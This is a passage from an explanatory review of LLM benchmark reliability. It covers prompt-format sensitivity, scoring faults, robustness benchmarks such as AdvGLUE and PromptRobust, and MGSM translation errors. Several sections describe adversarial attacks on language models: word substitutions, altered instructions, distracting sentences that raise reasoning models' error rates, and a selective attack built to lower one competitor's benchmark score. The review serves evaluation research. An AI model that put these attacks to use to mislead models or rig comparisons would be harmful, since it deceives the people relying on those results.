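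They took 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, the collection that Wang, Mishra and colleagues used for held-out tasks, and gave the models one or five worked examples. In one task, the model had to sort passages into four types of stereotype. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. In another task, writing "comment" and "answer" in lowercase instead of capitals raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.4%.

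Sclar and colleagues measure sensitivity by the spread, the difference between the best and worst accuracy m over a set of formats p₁ to pₙ:

spread = max m(pᵢ, D) − min m(pᵢ, D)

With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points across several versions of Llama 2 and Falcon. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not remove the spread.

Trying more formats can widen a spread but never narrow it. On about 17% of the tasks, going from ten formats to 20 would add at least five points. To search hundreds of formats with less computation, Sclar and colleagues treated the choice of format like a gambler's choice among slot machines with unknown payouts. Their program, FormatSpread, estimates each format's accuracy and tracks how uncertain the estimate is. It draws a plausible accuracy for each format, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of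 samples, and updates that format's estimate. It uses half of its tests to find the best format this way and half to find the worst.

Across 320 formats, the median spread was 6.4 points for GPT-3.5 and 17.1 for Llama 2 70B. The largest spread for GPT-3.5 was 56 points. Formats that suited one model often did not suit another. When either Llama 2 70B or the 13B version led the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that it would trail by at least two points in a different format. A comparison that uses a single format may therefore partly reflect which model that format suits.

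### Whether the scoring is to blame

A score also depends on how the scoring program decides which answers are correct. These studies usually used one of two methods. In exact matching, the program looks for the expected answer at the start of the reply. In probability ranking, the model writes no reply, and the program checks whether the model gives the correct option a higher probability than the others.

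Sclar and colleagues used probability ranking for most of their results and compared it with exact matching. A single small format change shifted accuracy by at least five points in 24% of cases under exact matching and 11% under probability ranking. Their GPT-3.5 figures come from exact matching because OpenAI did not provide the probabilities that ranking needs.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. They tested seven instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of each prompt, and scored the answers both with the usual methods and with a language model as judge. The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was given the question, the correct answer and the reply, and marked whether the reply meant the same as the correct answer.

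On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI games, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 under probability ranking ranged from 25% to 90%, depending on the prompt. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with half a point when the judge scored the answers. (Hua and colleagues give the range with the judge as 17 points, but 12 scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least three points. The range was probably 1.7 points.) Gemma 2 could answer the questions whichever prompt was used, but the ranking of option letters failed to register its correct answers under some prompts.

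The order of the models became more stable too. Hua and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two prompts put the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. For four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation over pairs of prompts rose from 0.30 with the usual method to 0.92 with the judge. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it was 0.96 with either method. The MATH program simplifies expressions and recognises when two of them are equal, so it rarely rejects a correct answer because of how it is written.

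Two of their other results support the opposing view. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the correlation for the four open models was only 0.50 even with the judge. The headline figure of 0.90 includes three stronger proprietary models. Adding models that nearly always rank highest raises a rank correlation without making comparisons between similar models more reliable.

In their human check, annotators marked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 prompts. On 27% of the questions, the model was right under some prompts and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, this happened with 48% of the questions. The models always chose their most probable next word, so random sampling does not explain the changes. Average accuracy stayed steady because gains and losses largely cancelled out.

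The disagreement between the two studies is therefore smaller than it looks. Sclar and colleagues tested models from 2023 and earlier, several of which had no instruction tuning, whereas Hua and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models from 2024 and 2025. If a recent model's score changes by tens of points between ordinary wordings, the scoring program is the first thing to check. Even with good scoring, wording affects individual answers, which matters to someone who asks a question only once.

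Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, show that a scoring fault can easily be mistaken for a weakness in the model. They tested small open models on ARC-Challenge and counted an answer as correct if its first character was the right letter. When a prompt asked for reasoning before the answer, the replies began with words like "Let" or "First", and the average accuracy of five models fell from 79.6% to 14.2%. Searching the replies for phrases such as "Final answer" brought the average back to 75.5%, and having each model add one letter at the end of its reasoning brought it to 80.8%.

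Karmakar and Chatterjee leave that prompt out of their measure of robustness and still find large spreads among the other four. On SST-2, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini had a spread of 8.4 points, while the larger Mistral 7B had a spread of 50 points. Across ten models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, size predicted the spread poorly. But some of the remaining spread may again come from how replies were scored. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a spread of 91.6 points on SST-2, so it scored below 9% with at least one prompt. As with the distilled Llama model's score on AdvGLUE, the most likely cause is replies that the scoring program could not read.

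Scoring cannot explain every case. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had to decide whether contract clauses contained a promise not to sue. With the benchmark's standard prompt, which includes worked examples, the model answered "yes" to 304 of 308 clauses, and about half of those answers were wrong. A "yes" is easy to score correctly, and the model did much better with a simpler prompt that had no examples, so the wording had changed its judgement. The examples did harm in this test, unlike in PromptRobust.

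### Newer models

The broadest recent test, *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), compared GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 with open models from the Llama and Qwen families. It applied set kinds of change to existing benchmarks, whereas PromptRobust's attacks search for the most damaging change. The changes could affect the question as well as the text around it. Expert annotators and a language model checked samples of the altered items, and 99.8% of the cases they judged had kept all the information needed for the answer.

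The table shows how many points of accuracy a model lost under the worst change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Padding means extra spaces, line breaks or quotation marks around the prompt. Added context includes personas and emotional phrases.

| Model | Typos and word spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
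| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that the leading models are sensitive in much the same way as smaller ones. Their table supports this for typos, where Claude Opus 4.5 lost only three points less than a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. It doesn't support it for padding, where the small Llama lost 21.6 points and the two commercial models lost less than two. The figures for GPT-5 also understate its ability, because Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning to save computation. Chance makes all the figures somewhat too high, since each is the worst result in its group.

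Paraphrasing the questions did little harm to most models' performance, which agrees with the findings of Hua and colleagues. However, GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues point out that its rewording may have made the questions more uniform and therefore easier.

They also split the variation in a model's answers into a part due to the questions and a part due to the wording. Let Y be 1 if the model answers a question correctly under a given wording and 0 if not. Then

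Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

V_item measures how much the questions differ in their average score across wordings, and V_prompt measures how much the result on the same question varies with the wording. Suppose a model's accuracy is 50%. If it gets the same half of the questions right under every wording, all the variance is in V_item. If it gets each question right under half of the wordings, all the variance is in V_prompt.

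By this measure, wording accounts for up to half of the variance for some models. A large share can mean either that a model's answers often change with the wording or that it makes few mistakes for other reasons. For example, suppose a model gets 98% of the questions right under every wording and the other 2% right under half of the wordings. Its accuracy is 99%, but V_prompt is 0.0050 out of a total variance of 0.0099, or about half. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so V_prompt also includes any randomness in the model's output.

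They also found that a single kind of change altered the order of the models in 63% of cases, which matters more in practice. *MemToC* (2026) reports a similar result for small open models that receive a wrong answer from a software tool. Switching between three wordings of the question changed how often a model kept to its own answer by 7 to 15 points, at least as much as most differences between models. One Qwen model came first with one wording and last with another. Deleting a sentence that told the model it could not call the tool again also made it follow correct tool results 9.3 points less often, although the sentence did not mention the tool's reliability.

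*AlienBench* (2026), a creative test that scores how far a model's inventions depart from the familiar, gives figures for the leading models of autumn 2026. Across six wordings of the prompt, GPT-6 Astra's mean score ranged from 2.13 to 5.07 and Claude Opus 5.5's from 3.80 to 6.57. Claude scored higher with four of the wordings and GPT-6 Astra with two. This variation is weaker evidence of a fault than a change in accuracy would be, because the task has no correct answer. One wording also leaves out the request to imagine anything, so a sensible writer might respond to it differently too.

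### Repairing the instruction

The simplest remedies change how a model is tested, without making it any better at reading a damaged instruction. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting a range of scores over several plausible formats instead of a single score, and Hua and colleagues recommend using a judge that can recognise a correct answer in any form.

In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of making models more robust to altered instructions. They took six instructions from the PromptBench library for each of three GLUE tasks, altered them with DeepWordBug and TextFooler, and tested Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5. The attacks could not change the answer labels. Without any remedy, the average PDR was 0.19 for Llama 3 and 0.06 for Flan-T5.

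The most effective approach was to have a language model correct the instruction before using it. Given a few examples of corrections, the model might turn "Evaluane the sentiment of the given text and clahsify it" back into the original. This lowered the PDR by 42% on average, and repeating the correction until the text stopped changing lowered it by 44%. A model finetuned to make such corrections lowered it by 59%.

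Other methods were less effective. Agrawal and colleagues had a model produce several versions of the instruction and took a majority vote over the resulting answers, which lowered the PDR by 33%. Training the model to give a damaged instruction the same internal representation as the clean one lowered it by 34%. Replacing important words with ones that made the instruction more probable as text increased the PDR by 16%, perhaps because an instruction can be fluent and still describe the wrong task.

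Typos were much easier to repair than synonyms. Simple correction reduced the PDR for DeepWordBug from 0.077 to 0.016, but for TextFooler only from 0.174 to 0.130. The original word can usually be recovered from a misspelling, but nothing in the word "emotion" indicates that it replaced "sentiment". The finetuned corrector did better on synonyms, with a PDR of 0.072, but its training pairs came from AdvGLUE and PromptBench, so it was trained on much the same kinds of changes as it was tested on. The experiments also covered only two fairly small models and three classification tasks. A developer who uses one instruction for thousands of samples can remove typos more easily by proofreading it.

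## Whether an attack found on one model works on another

AdvGLUE is a fixed test, in which every model gets the same items. Most of its altered sentences were selected because they had misled versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which served as surrogates for the models tested later. Researchers gave GPT-4 these same sentences, without attacking GPT-4 itself. In an adaptive test, the tester searches for new damaging changes against each model. A fixed test can find a model's weaknesses only to the extent that attacks on the surrogates also work on that model. It can also put the surrogates at a disadvantage, because the testers chose items that had misled them.

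### Choosing items by one model's mistakes

Suppose that two models, A and B, each answer six of ten altered sentences correctly:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Model B | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

If a tester keeps only the items that A gets wrong, items 1 to 4 remain. A scores 0% on these and B scores 50%, although they have the same score on the full set. If the tester had used B as the surrogate and kept items 3 to 6, B would have scored 0% and A 50%.

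Using both models as surrogates would leave only items 3 and 4, on which both score 0%. A third model that also gets six of the ten right, but fails on items 4, 7, 8 and 9, would score 50%. Adding surrogates therefore makes the test fair between them, but the test still favours other models that make different mistakes. The advantage disappears only if all the models fail on the same items.

### The surrogates in AdvGLUE

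AdvGLUE includes a paraphrase or a sentence with altered words only if it misled BERT, RoBERTa and a combination of RoBERTa models. Wang and colleagues estimate that this requirement and the limit on changed words together removed around 60–80% of the word-level examples, though their detailed figures average 77% to 85% depending on the task. On its own, the requirement to mislead all three removed between 41% (MNLI) and 64% (QNLI). So even among three closely related models, many attacks that succeeded on one failed on another.

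The three surrogates would score zero on the sentences that passed this filter. The BERT and RoBERTa models in the published results score higher because they are new copies, finetuned with different random seeds. (A seed determines the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples.) The new RoBERTa got between 50% and 60% right on each of the five kinds of word-level attack. Some attacks failed on this second copy of the same model, so they must have depended on chance features of a single training run.

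Wang and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a model could top the leaderboard just by making different errors from the surrogates. They reply that their filtering selects weaknesses many models share, and they cite ELECTRA, which averaged 41.69% on AdvGLUE, below RoBERTa's 50.21%, even though it was not a surrogate.

The results for the separate tasks make this reply less convincing:

| Task | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
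|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 58.5% | 58.6% |
| QNLI | 52.5% | 57.5% |
| QQP | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| RTE | 45.4% | 23.0% |
| MNLI, matched / mismatched | 50.8% / 39.6% | 14.6% / 20.2% |

The two MNLI scores are for texts from the same genres as the training data and for texts from other genres. ELECTRA equalled or beat RoBERTa on three tasks, so its deficit comes entirely from RTE and MNLI. On both, it scored below what guessing would give (50% on RTE and 33% on MNLI), so it must have chosen wrong answers systematically. It would be odd for attacks on other models to cause this in ELECTRA more reliably than in a second copy of RoBERTa. A scoring fault such as swapped labels could also produce these scores, which the paper does not investigate.

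T5 illustrates the objection better. It was about a point behind RoBERTa on ordinary GLUE but nearly seven points ahead on AdvGLUE. The test may have put RoBERTa at a disadvantage, but T5 may also be more robust. The distractions and human-written items provide a partial check, because they did not have to pass the transfer filter. On these, T5 was far ahead of RoBERTa on the CheckList templates (69% against 38%) and the AdvSQuAD items (53% against 35%), about level on distractions and ANLI, and slightly behind on StressTest's numerical problems. The filter may have widened T5's overall lead, but it can't explain the leads on CheckList and AdvSQuAD.

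### Instructions borrowed from another model

PromptRobust's attacks, which alter the instruction instead of the sample, transferred poorly. Zhu and colleagues took the instructions that had done the most damage to one model and tried them on another. They did this for every pairing of four models and all seven attacks. Averaging their results over the seven attacks gives these performance drop rates (PDRs), the shares of the clean score that each model lost:

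| Model tested | Attacked directly | With ChatGPT's instructions | With Flan-T5-large's | With Flan-UL2's | With Vicuna's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.18 | – | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5-large | 0.13 | 0.03 | – | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Flan-UL2 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – | 0.01 |
| Vicuna | 0.69 | 0.06 | −0.45 | −0.34 | – |

Every model except Vicuna lost less than half as much performance with instructions altered to attack another model as it did when attacked directly, and usually less than a quarter. Vicuna's negative figures would mean that the altered instructions helped it, but they are unreliable because its scores with the original instructions were often close to zero.

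The effects also varied widely around these averages. BertAttack's instructions for Flan-T5-large had the largest average effect on ChatGPT, a PDR of 0.18, with a standard deviation of 0.32. The standard deviation exceeded the size of the average in every combination of models and attack except one, where both rounded to 0.00. Some borrowed instructions lowered the score substantially, many barely changed it, and a few raised it.

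Zhu and colleagues suggest that attackers could use small open models to find instructions that work on ChatGPT, since attacks transferred better to ChatGPT than to the two Flan models. But ChatGPT's performance also fell more under direct attack. Instructions found by attacking Flan-T5-large lowered ChatGPT's performance about 31% as much as a direct attack did, compared with about 45% for Flan-UL2, so ChatGPT was not unusually vulnerable to transferred attacks.

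These results matter for judging GPT-4's robustness, because Zhu and colleagues tested it only with instructions found by attacking ChatGPT. They justify this in a footnote by saying that adversarial prompts transfer, and cite the section where they call the transfer "marginal". Elsewhere they acknowledge that GPT-4 may appear robust because the attacks transfer weakly.

GPT-4's average PDR of 0.08 equals Flan-UL2's and is lower than Flan-T5-large's 0.13, but Zhu and colleagues attacked both Flan models directly. With ChatGPT's instructions, the Flan models had PDRs of only 0.02 and 0.03, so GPT-4 was the least robust of the three on this fairer comparison. The comparison is still imperfect because the Flan models got only the most damaging of ChatGPT's instructions, which should have increased their losses, and GPT-4 answered fewer samples. ChatGPT's instructions may also work better on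 GPT-4 because the same company developed both.

### Why the two benchmarks differ

AdvGLUE's attacks seem to transfer between models much better than PromptRobust's, mainly because Wang and colleagues removed the attacks that didn't transfer. Zhu and colleagues did not remove such attacks from PromptRobust. Before the filtering, AdvGLUE's attacks, like PromptRobust's, transferred only in part.

The surrogates in AdvGLUE had also all learned the tasks from the same GLUE training data, so they may have relied on the same words in a sentence. The models in PromptRobust had learned instruction-following from different data. An altered instruction can lower one model's score by making it reply in a form that the scoring program does not recognise, while another model still answers "positive" or "negative".

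An attack can also appear to transfer when the altered sentence has a different correct answer but keeps its old label, because every model that reads the sentence correctly is then marked wrong. A filter that selects for transfer keeps such items, so people need to check its output, as they did for AdvGLUE.

### Distracting sentences and reasoning models

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) tested whether attacks found on an ordinary model transfer to one that reasons at length before answering in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*. Attacking a reasoning model directly is slow and expensive, so they used DeepSeek V3 as a stand-in for DeepSeek R1. They started with 2,000 mathematics problems and kept the 1,618 that V3 answered correctly. GPT-4o then added words before or after each problem and revised them until V3 answered incorrectly, up to a limit of 20 revisions.

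The attack worked on V3 for 574 problems, or 35%. R1 got 114 of these altered problems wrong, a transfer rate of about 20%. When the researchers checked the 114 by hand, only about 60% still had their original meaning, and R1's answer was actually wrong on about 80% of those. That leaves about 55 valid cases, just under 10% of the attacks that worked on V3. R1 might have got some of these problems wrong even without the added words.

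Rajeev and colleagues then chose three sentences that could follow any problem: advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" They tried each sentence on 225 problems and compared R1's error rate with its usual 1.5%. The saving advice multiplied the error rate by 1.7, and the question about 175 doubled it. The cat sentence had no effect on R1 and raised the error rate of a smaller model distilled from it by only 24%. Rajeev and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that this sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

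Their headline result is that R1's error rate tripled, from 1.5% to 4.5%. However, the 4.5% counts a problem if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, so R1 had three chances to fail. If each attempt had an independent 1.5% chance of error, three attempts without any added sentence would produce at least one error in

1 − (1 − 0.015)³ ≈ 4.4%

of cases. Errors tend to recur on the same hard problems, so the true figure for three plain attempts would be lower, but the tripling still greatly overstates the effect. The results for the separate sentences are fairer, though with 225 problems an increase from 1.5% to 3% amounts to only three or four more errors.

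The question about 175 both distracts the model and suggests an answer, a hint that a student might also take. In one geometry problem, R1 correctly gave the length of a side as 61. With the question added, it wrote about seven times as much, failed to find a consistent solution and settled on 175, writing that the problem had suggested this value.

Researchers can test distraction without using a surrogate model. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues build arithmetic problems from diagrams of their reasoning steps and insert irrelevant information at chosen points. They report that the added information affects both which steps a model takes and whether it gets the arithmetic right. This design avoids the selection problem because no model's mistakes determine which distractions go into the test.

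### Attacks that single out one model

Poor transfer makes it possible to lower one model's score while leaving its competitors almost untouched. Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, tried this on 285 questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They attacked each of three open models in turn and gave the altered questions to all three. With BAE, an attack that uses BERT to propose new words, the results were:

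| Questions altered against | Mistral 7B | Qwen2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model (original questions) | 59% | 74% | 69% |
| Mistral 7B | 47% | 68% | 64% |
| Qwen2 7B | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 69% | 53% |

The attacked model lost between 12 and 22 points, and the other two lost between 5 and 9. Qwen2 scored highest on the original questions and on those altered to attack either of the other models. On the questions altered to attack Qwen2, it scored eight points below Llama 3.1. Each score has a standard error of nearly three points, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the attacked model lost the most every time.

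Dubrovsky and colleagues say these ordinary attacks are not very selective, and that the gaps between the attacked model and the others rarely exceeded five points. But their own results for BAE show gaps of 6 to 14 points. A tester could therefore change a ranking unintentionally by choosing one of the competing models as the surrogate.

They then made the attack deliberately selective by accepting a change only if the target answered wrongly and the other models answered correctly. Mistral's accuracy fell by 13 points, while Qwen2's stayed the same and Llama 3.1's rose by two. In a comparison of two Qwen2 models, the one with 7 billion parameters fell from 74% to 58%, and the one with 1.5 billion rose from 58% to 62%. (Some of the larger drops in the paper come from a single subject, college chemistry, and are not comparable with the rest.)

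The paper reports no human check of the altered questions, only automatic limits on how much they could differ from the originals. But in the selective attacks, the other models had to answer the altered questions correctly, which is some evidence that the right answers hadn't changed. A company could use this method to make a competitor look worse, and Dubrovsky and colleagues recommend independent audits and regularly updated questions as safeguards.

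### What a fixed test says about the worst case

A model's worst-case accuracy is the share of items it gets right whichever permitted change an attacker makes. For a model f and N items, with C the set of permitted changes, it is

W(f) = (1 / N) · Σ min over δ in C of 1[f(x + δ) = y]

where 1[·] is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. A fixed test replaces this search with one change per item, δ_g, found by attacking a surrogate g:

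F(f) = (1 / N) · Σ 1[f(x + δ_g) = y]

Since δ_g is one of the permitted changes, F(f) cannot be lower than W(f). The score on the fixed test is therefore an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, as long as the labels are correct. If attacks transfer poorly, this limit can be far above the true worst-case accuracy. Qwen2 scored 68% and 69% on questions altered to fool the other two models, but 52% on questions altered to fool Qwen2 itself. The 52% is also an upper limit, because BAE tries only a small part of the changes an attacker could make.

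The rule applies only if the test keeps every item, including those where the attack failed. AdvGLUE keeps only the successful word changes and paraphrases, so its score can be lower than the worst-case accuracy on the original dataset. In the ten-item example, model A scored 0% on the four selected items even though it withstood the changes to the other six. An AdvGLUE score of 60% therefore does not mean an attacker could reduce a model's accuracy to 60% on ordinary film reviews.

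An adaptive test sets a tighter upper limit on a model's accuracy under attack, and it compares models more fairly because each faces attacks made for it. In the BAE results, the three directly attacked models scored 47%, 52% and 53%, and Qwen2's five-point lead over Llama 3.1 on the original questions disappeared. But the tester has to repeat the search for every new model, often with access to its answer probabilities, and people have to check a new set of labels each time. A fixed test needs that check only once, and a wrong answer to a correctly labelled item is a real mistake. A high score on a fixed test is much weaker evidence, because a direct attack might still find many more mistakes.

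## MGSM: the same arithmetic problems in eleven languages

MGSM (Multilingual Grade School Math) measures cross-lingual transfer, meaning whether a model that can solve an arithmetic problem in English can also solve it in Swahili or Japanese. The comparison is fair only if the eleven versions of each problem are equivalent and the scoring program extracts answers equally well in every language. In 2025, Google researchers found faults in both the translations and the scoring. After they corrected these faults, most of the gap between languages disappeared for the best models.

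### The problems and their translation

MGSM takes its problems from GSM8K, an English dataset from OpenAI. For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had people write about 8,500 word problems and set aside about 1,000 of them for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve them all. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. That makes 96 cookies, so each person gets 6. Based on how often workers agreed on the answers, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems had serious errors.

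These problems were hard for the models of 2021. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from finetuned versions of GPT-3 and roughly estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of them, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 has. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% when it wrote out its working and 5.2% when it gave only the answer.

A year later, Shi, Suzgun and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners*, took the first 250 problems in GSM8K's official test list and had professionals translate them into Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. With the English originals, the set has 2,750 questions. The translators were native speakers with at least two years' experience and signed a declaration that they would not use machine translation. Thai had five translators, Russian had three,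 Chinese and German had two each, and the other six languages had one each.

The translation company had a second translator check a random subset of the translations and compared the texts with the output of popular translation programs. These checks are good at detecting machine translation but less good at catching human errors, because the second translator did not read anything outside the subset.

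The correct answers are whole numbers, and Shi and colleagues kept them in Arabic numerals (0 to 9) in every language, including Bengali, which has its own digits. A program can then compare a model's answer with the same number in all eleven languages, provided the model writes its answer in the expected form.

### One problem under four methods

One of the worked examples in the prompts is about Roger, who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans with 3 balls in each. Shi and colleagues compared four ways of getting an answer when the question is in German:

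| Method | What the model receives | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | The German question | "11" |
| Reasoning in the question's language | The German question | In German: 2 cans of 3 balls make 6, 5 + 6 = 11 |
| Reasoning in English | The German question | In English: 2 cans of 3 balls make 6, 5 + 6 = 11 |
| Translation into English first | An English version from Google Translate | In English: 2 cans of 3 balls make 6, 5 + 6 = 11 |

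The intermediate steps are called a chain of thought. In each method, the prompt first gave the model up to six worked examples in the right format. The two main models were PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. These were their average scores over the eleven languages:

| Method | PaLM-540B | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 18.6% | 11.7% |
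| Reasoning in the question's language | 48.1% | 26.4% |
| Reasoning in English | 51.3% | 31.6% |
| Translation into English first | 55.0% | 45.6% |

Writing out the steps more than doubled both models' average scores, whichever language the steps were in. These averages include English, where the three methods with reasoning are identical and PaLM scored 62.4%. Over the other ten languages, PaLM averaged 46.7% with reasoning in the question's language, 50.1% with reasoning in English and 54.2% with the question translated into English first.

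On the questions translated back into English, PaLM's accuracy was eight percentage points lower than on the English originals. A poor command of Thai or Bengali can't explain the gap, because PaLM was reading only English. The questions must have lost something either when people translated them from English or when Google Translate translated them back. The 2022 experiment can't separate these two causes, but it was an early sign that the human translations might contain errors.

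Another flaw in GPT-3's results by language is that some prompts contained fewer worked examples than others. GPT-3 could accept at most 2,048 tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it splits some scripts into many more tokens than English. Only one example fitted into the prompt in Russian, Thai, Telugu and Bengali, compared with six in English. GPT-3 solved 0.4% of the Telugu problems with reasoning in Telugu. Having only one example may partly explain this score, although PaLM solved 38.0% in Telugu with one example and 45.6% with six.

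The language of the worked examples strongly affected PaLM's accuracy. When Shi and colleagues gave it examples only in English and had it reason in English, its average accuracy fell from 51.3% to 34.7%. Accuracy in English stayed at 62.4%, so the average drop across the other languages was larger. Thai fell from 49.6% to 17.2% and Russian from 55.6% to 23.6%.

The examples did not have to be in the same language as the question, though. Shi and colleagues also tried one fixed set of six examples, one each in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and PaLM averaged 48.7%. On the five languages missing from this set (Japanese, Thai, Telugu, Bengali and Swahili), it averaged about 46%, compared with 27% when all the examples were in English. PaLM could evidently already do much of the arithmetic in these languages. Examples in several languages seem to have helped it use that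 ability, much as a few examples had helped LaMDA-PT handle film reviews.

Shi and colleagues also report no strong relation between PaLM's score in a language and the amount of text in that language in its training data. With reasoning in the question's language, the four rarest languages averaged 44.9% and six more common ones averaged 47.9%. This comparison leaves out English, which made up 78% of the training text and scored well above every other language, so it supports the conclusion only for languages with shares between 0.005% (Swahili) and 3.5% (German). Model size made a much larger difference, as the smaller PaLM models, with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, averaged only 4.0% and 20.0%.

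### The gap in 2025

MGSM became a usual test in announcements of new models, and average scores rose above 90%. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) first tested eleven recent models in the ordinary way for *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, a Google study that shares an author, Markus Freitag, with the original MGSM paper. They used the prompts and scoring program from Kaggle, a data science website that hosts a version of the benchmark. Each prompt, written in the question's language, asked for the reasoning first and then the answer on the last line after a keyword such as "Answer".

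Every model scored at least 94% in English and lower in all the other languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. It scored 95.2% in Swahili, which was strange because far more training text is available in French. Nearly all the models did relatively badly in French and relatively well in Russian. This weakness in French but not Swahili, shared by so many models from different companies, suggested a fault in the test.

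### Errors in the questions

Some translations had changed the problem. In one English question, a glass costs $5 but "every second glass" costs only 60% of the price. The German version gives the discount on "jedes weitere Glas", which means each additional glass. Four glasses then cost different amounts:

English: 5 + 3 + 5 + 3 = 16 dollars

German: 5 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 14 dollars

A model that understood the German would be marked wrong. Other German questions asked how many girls were in the scouts instead of how many were not, had a shopkeeper round prices up instead of to the nearest dollar, and said an orange cost "5 times less" than a watermelon instead of 5 dollars less.

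A wrong translation does not always lead to a wrong answer. Another German question had "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday", which made the problem invalid as written, but most of the models inferred the intended meaning and gave the expected answer.

The English originals had faults too, and Peter and colleagues changed 22 of the 250, or 8.8%. One was simply wrong. Adrien earned $40,000, which was 30% more than Lylah, and both salaries then rose by 40%. Lylah's salary would have been 40,000 / 1.3, or about $30,769, and the new total about $99,077. The expected answer was $95,200, which is right only if Lylah earned 30% less than Adrien:

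1.4 × (40,000 + 0.7 × 40,000) = 95,200

A second question introduced someone called Kim and ended by asking how much profit Lucas would make. Most of the other changes clarified ambiguous questions. One question didn't specify a unit for its answer. Billy needs a minute and a half to peel each of 60 potatoes and 5 seconds to cut it up, so the answer could be 95 minutes or 5,700 seconds. In another question, Kylie collects 25 shells on Monday and "2 times more" on Tuesday, which could mean 50 or 75.

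The 8.8% figure is consistent with Cobbe and colleagues' estimate that fewer than 2% of GSM8K's problems were broken. Most of the 22 questions had a likely reading, and the models usually found it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the expected answer to all but three of the original English questions. But some of that success may come from contamination, because GSM8K has been online since 2021. Peter and colleagues acknowledge that contamination would raise the English scores more than the others, making the gap look larger.

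Other multilingual tests have similar problems. *PluraMath* (2026), which extends the maths benchmark PolyMath to more languages, reports translation errors in PolyMath's existing versions and wrong answers in the English version. In a note written during that work, *Discovered Problems in PolyMath Dataset*, dardem lists three wrong reference answers that had spread from English to the other languages. A wrong reference answer shared by all languages lowers their scores by about the same amount, whereas a mistranslation creates a gap between them.

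### Errors in reading the answers

The scoring program caused the rest of the trouble. Kaggle's version looked for the keyword, removed all commas from the text after it and took the last number. It treated a full stop as a decimal point and deleted any zeros at the end of the decimals. This works for numbers in English format, but many French and German writers use a comma for decimals and a full stop or a space to separate thousands. The program turned correct answers written that way into wrong ones.

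| Answer as written | Meaning | Kaggle's program | Improved program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Two thousand, English format | 2000 | 2000 |
| 2.000 | Two thousand, with a full stop for thousands | 2 | 2000 |
| 2 000 | Two thousand, with a space for thousands | 000 | 2000 |
| 18,00 | Eighteen, written as a price | 1800 | 18 |

The improved program takes the last number in the whole reply, drops two zeros after a final comma or full stop, and then removes any remaining punctuation and spaces from the number. This works because every correct answer is a whole number. The program would still misread some replies, such as "18.0", which becomes 180. Peter and colleagues admit that such cases are easy to construct and advise against using the program unchanged on other tests.

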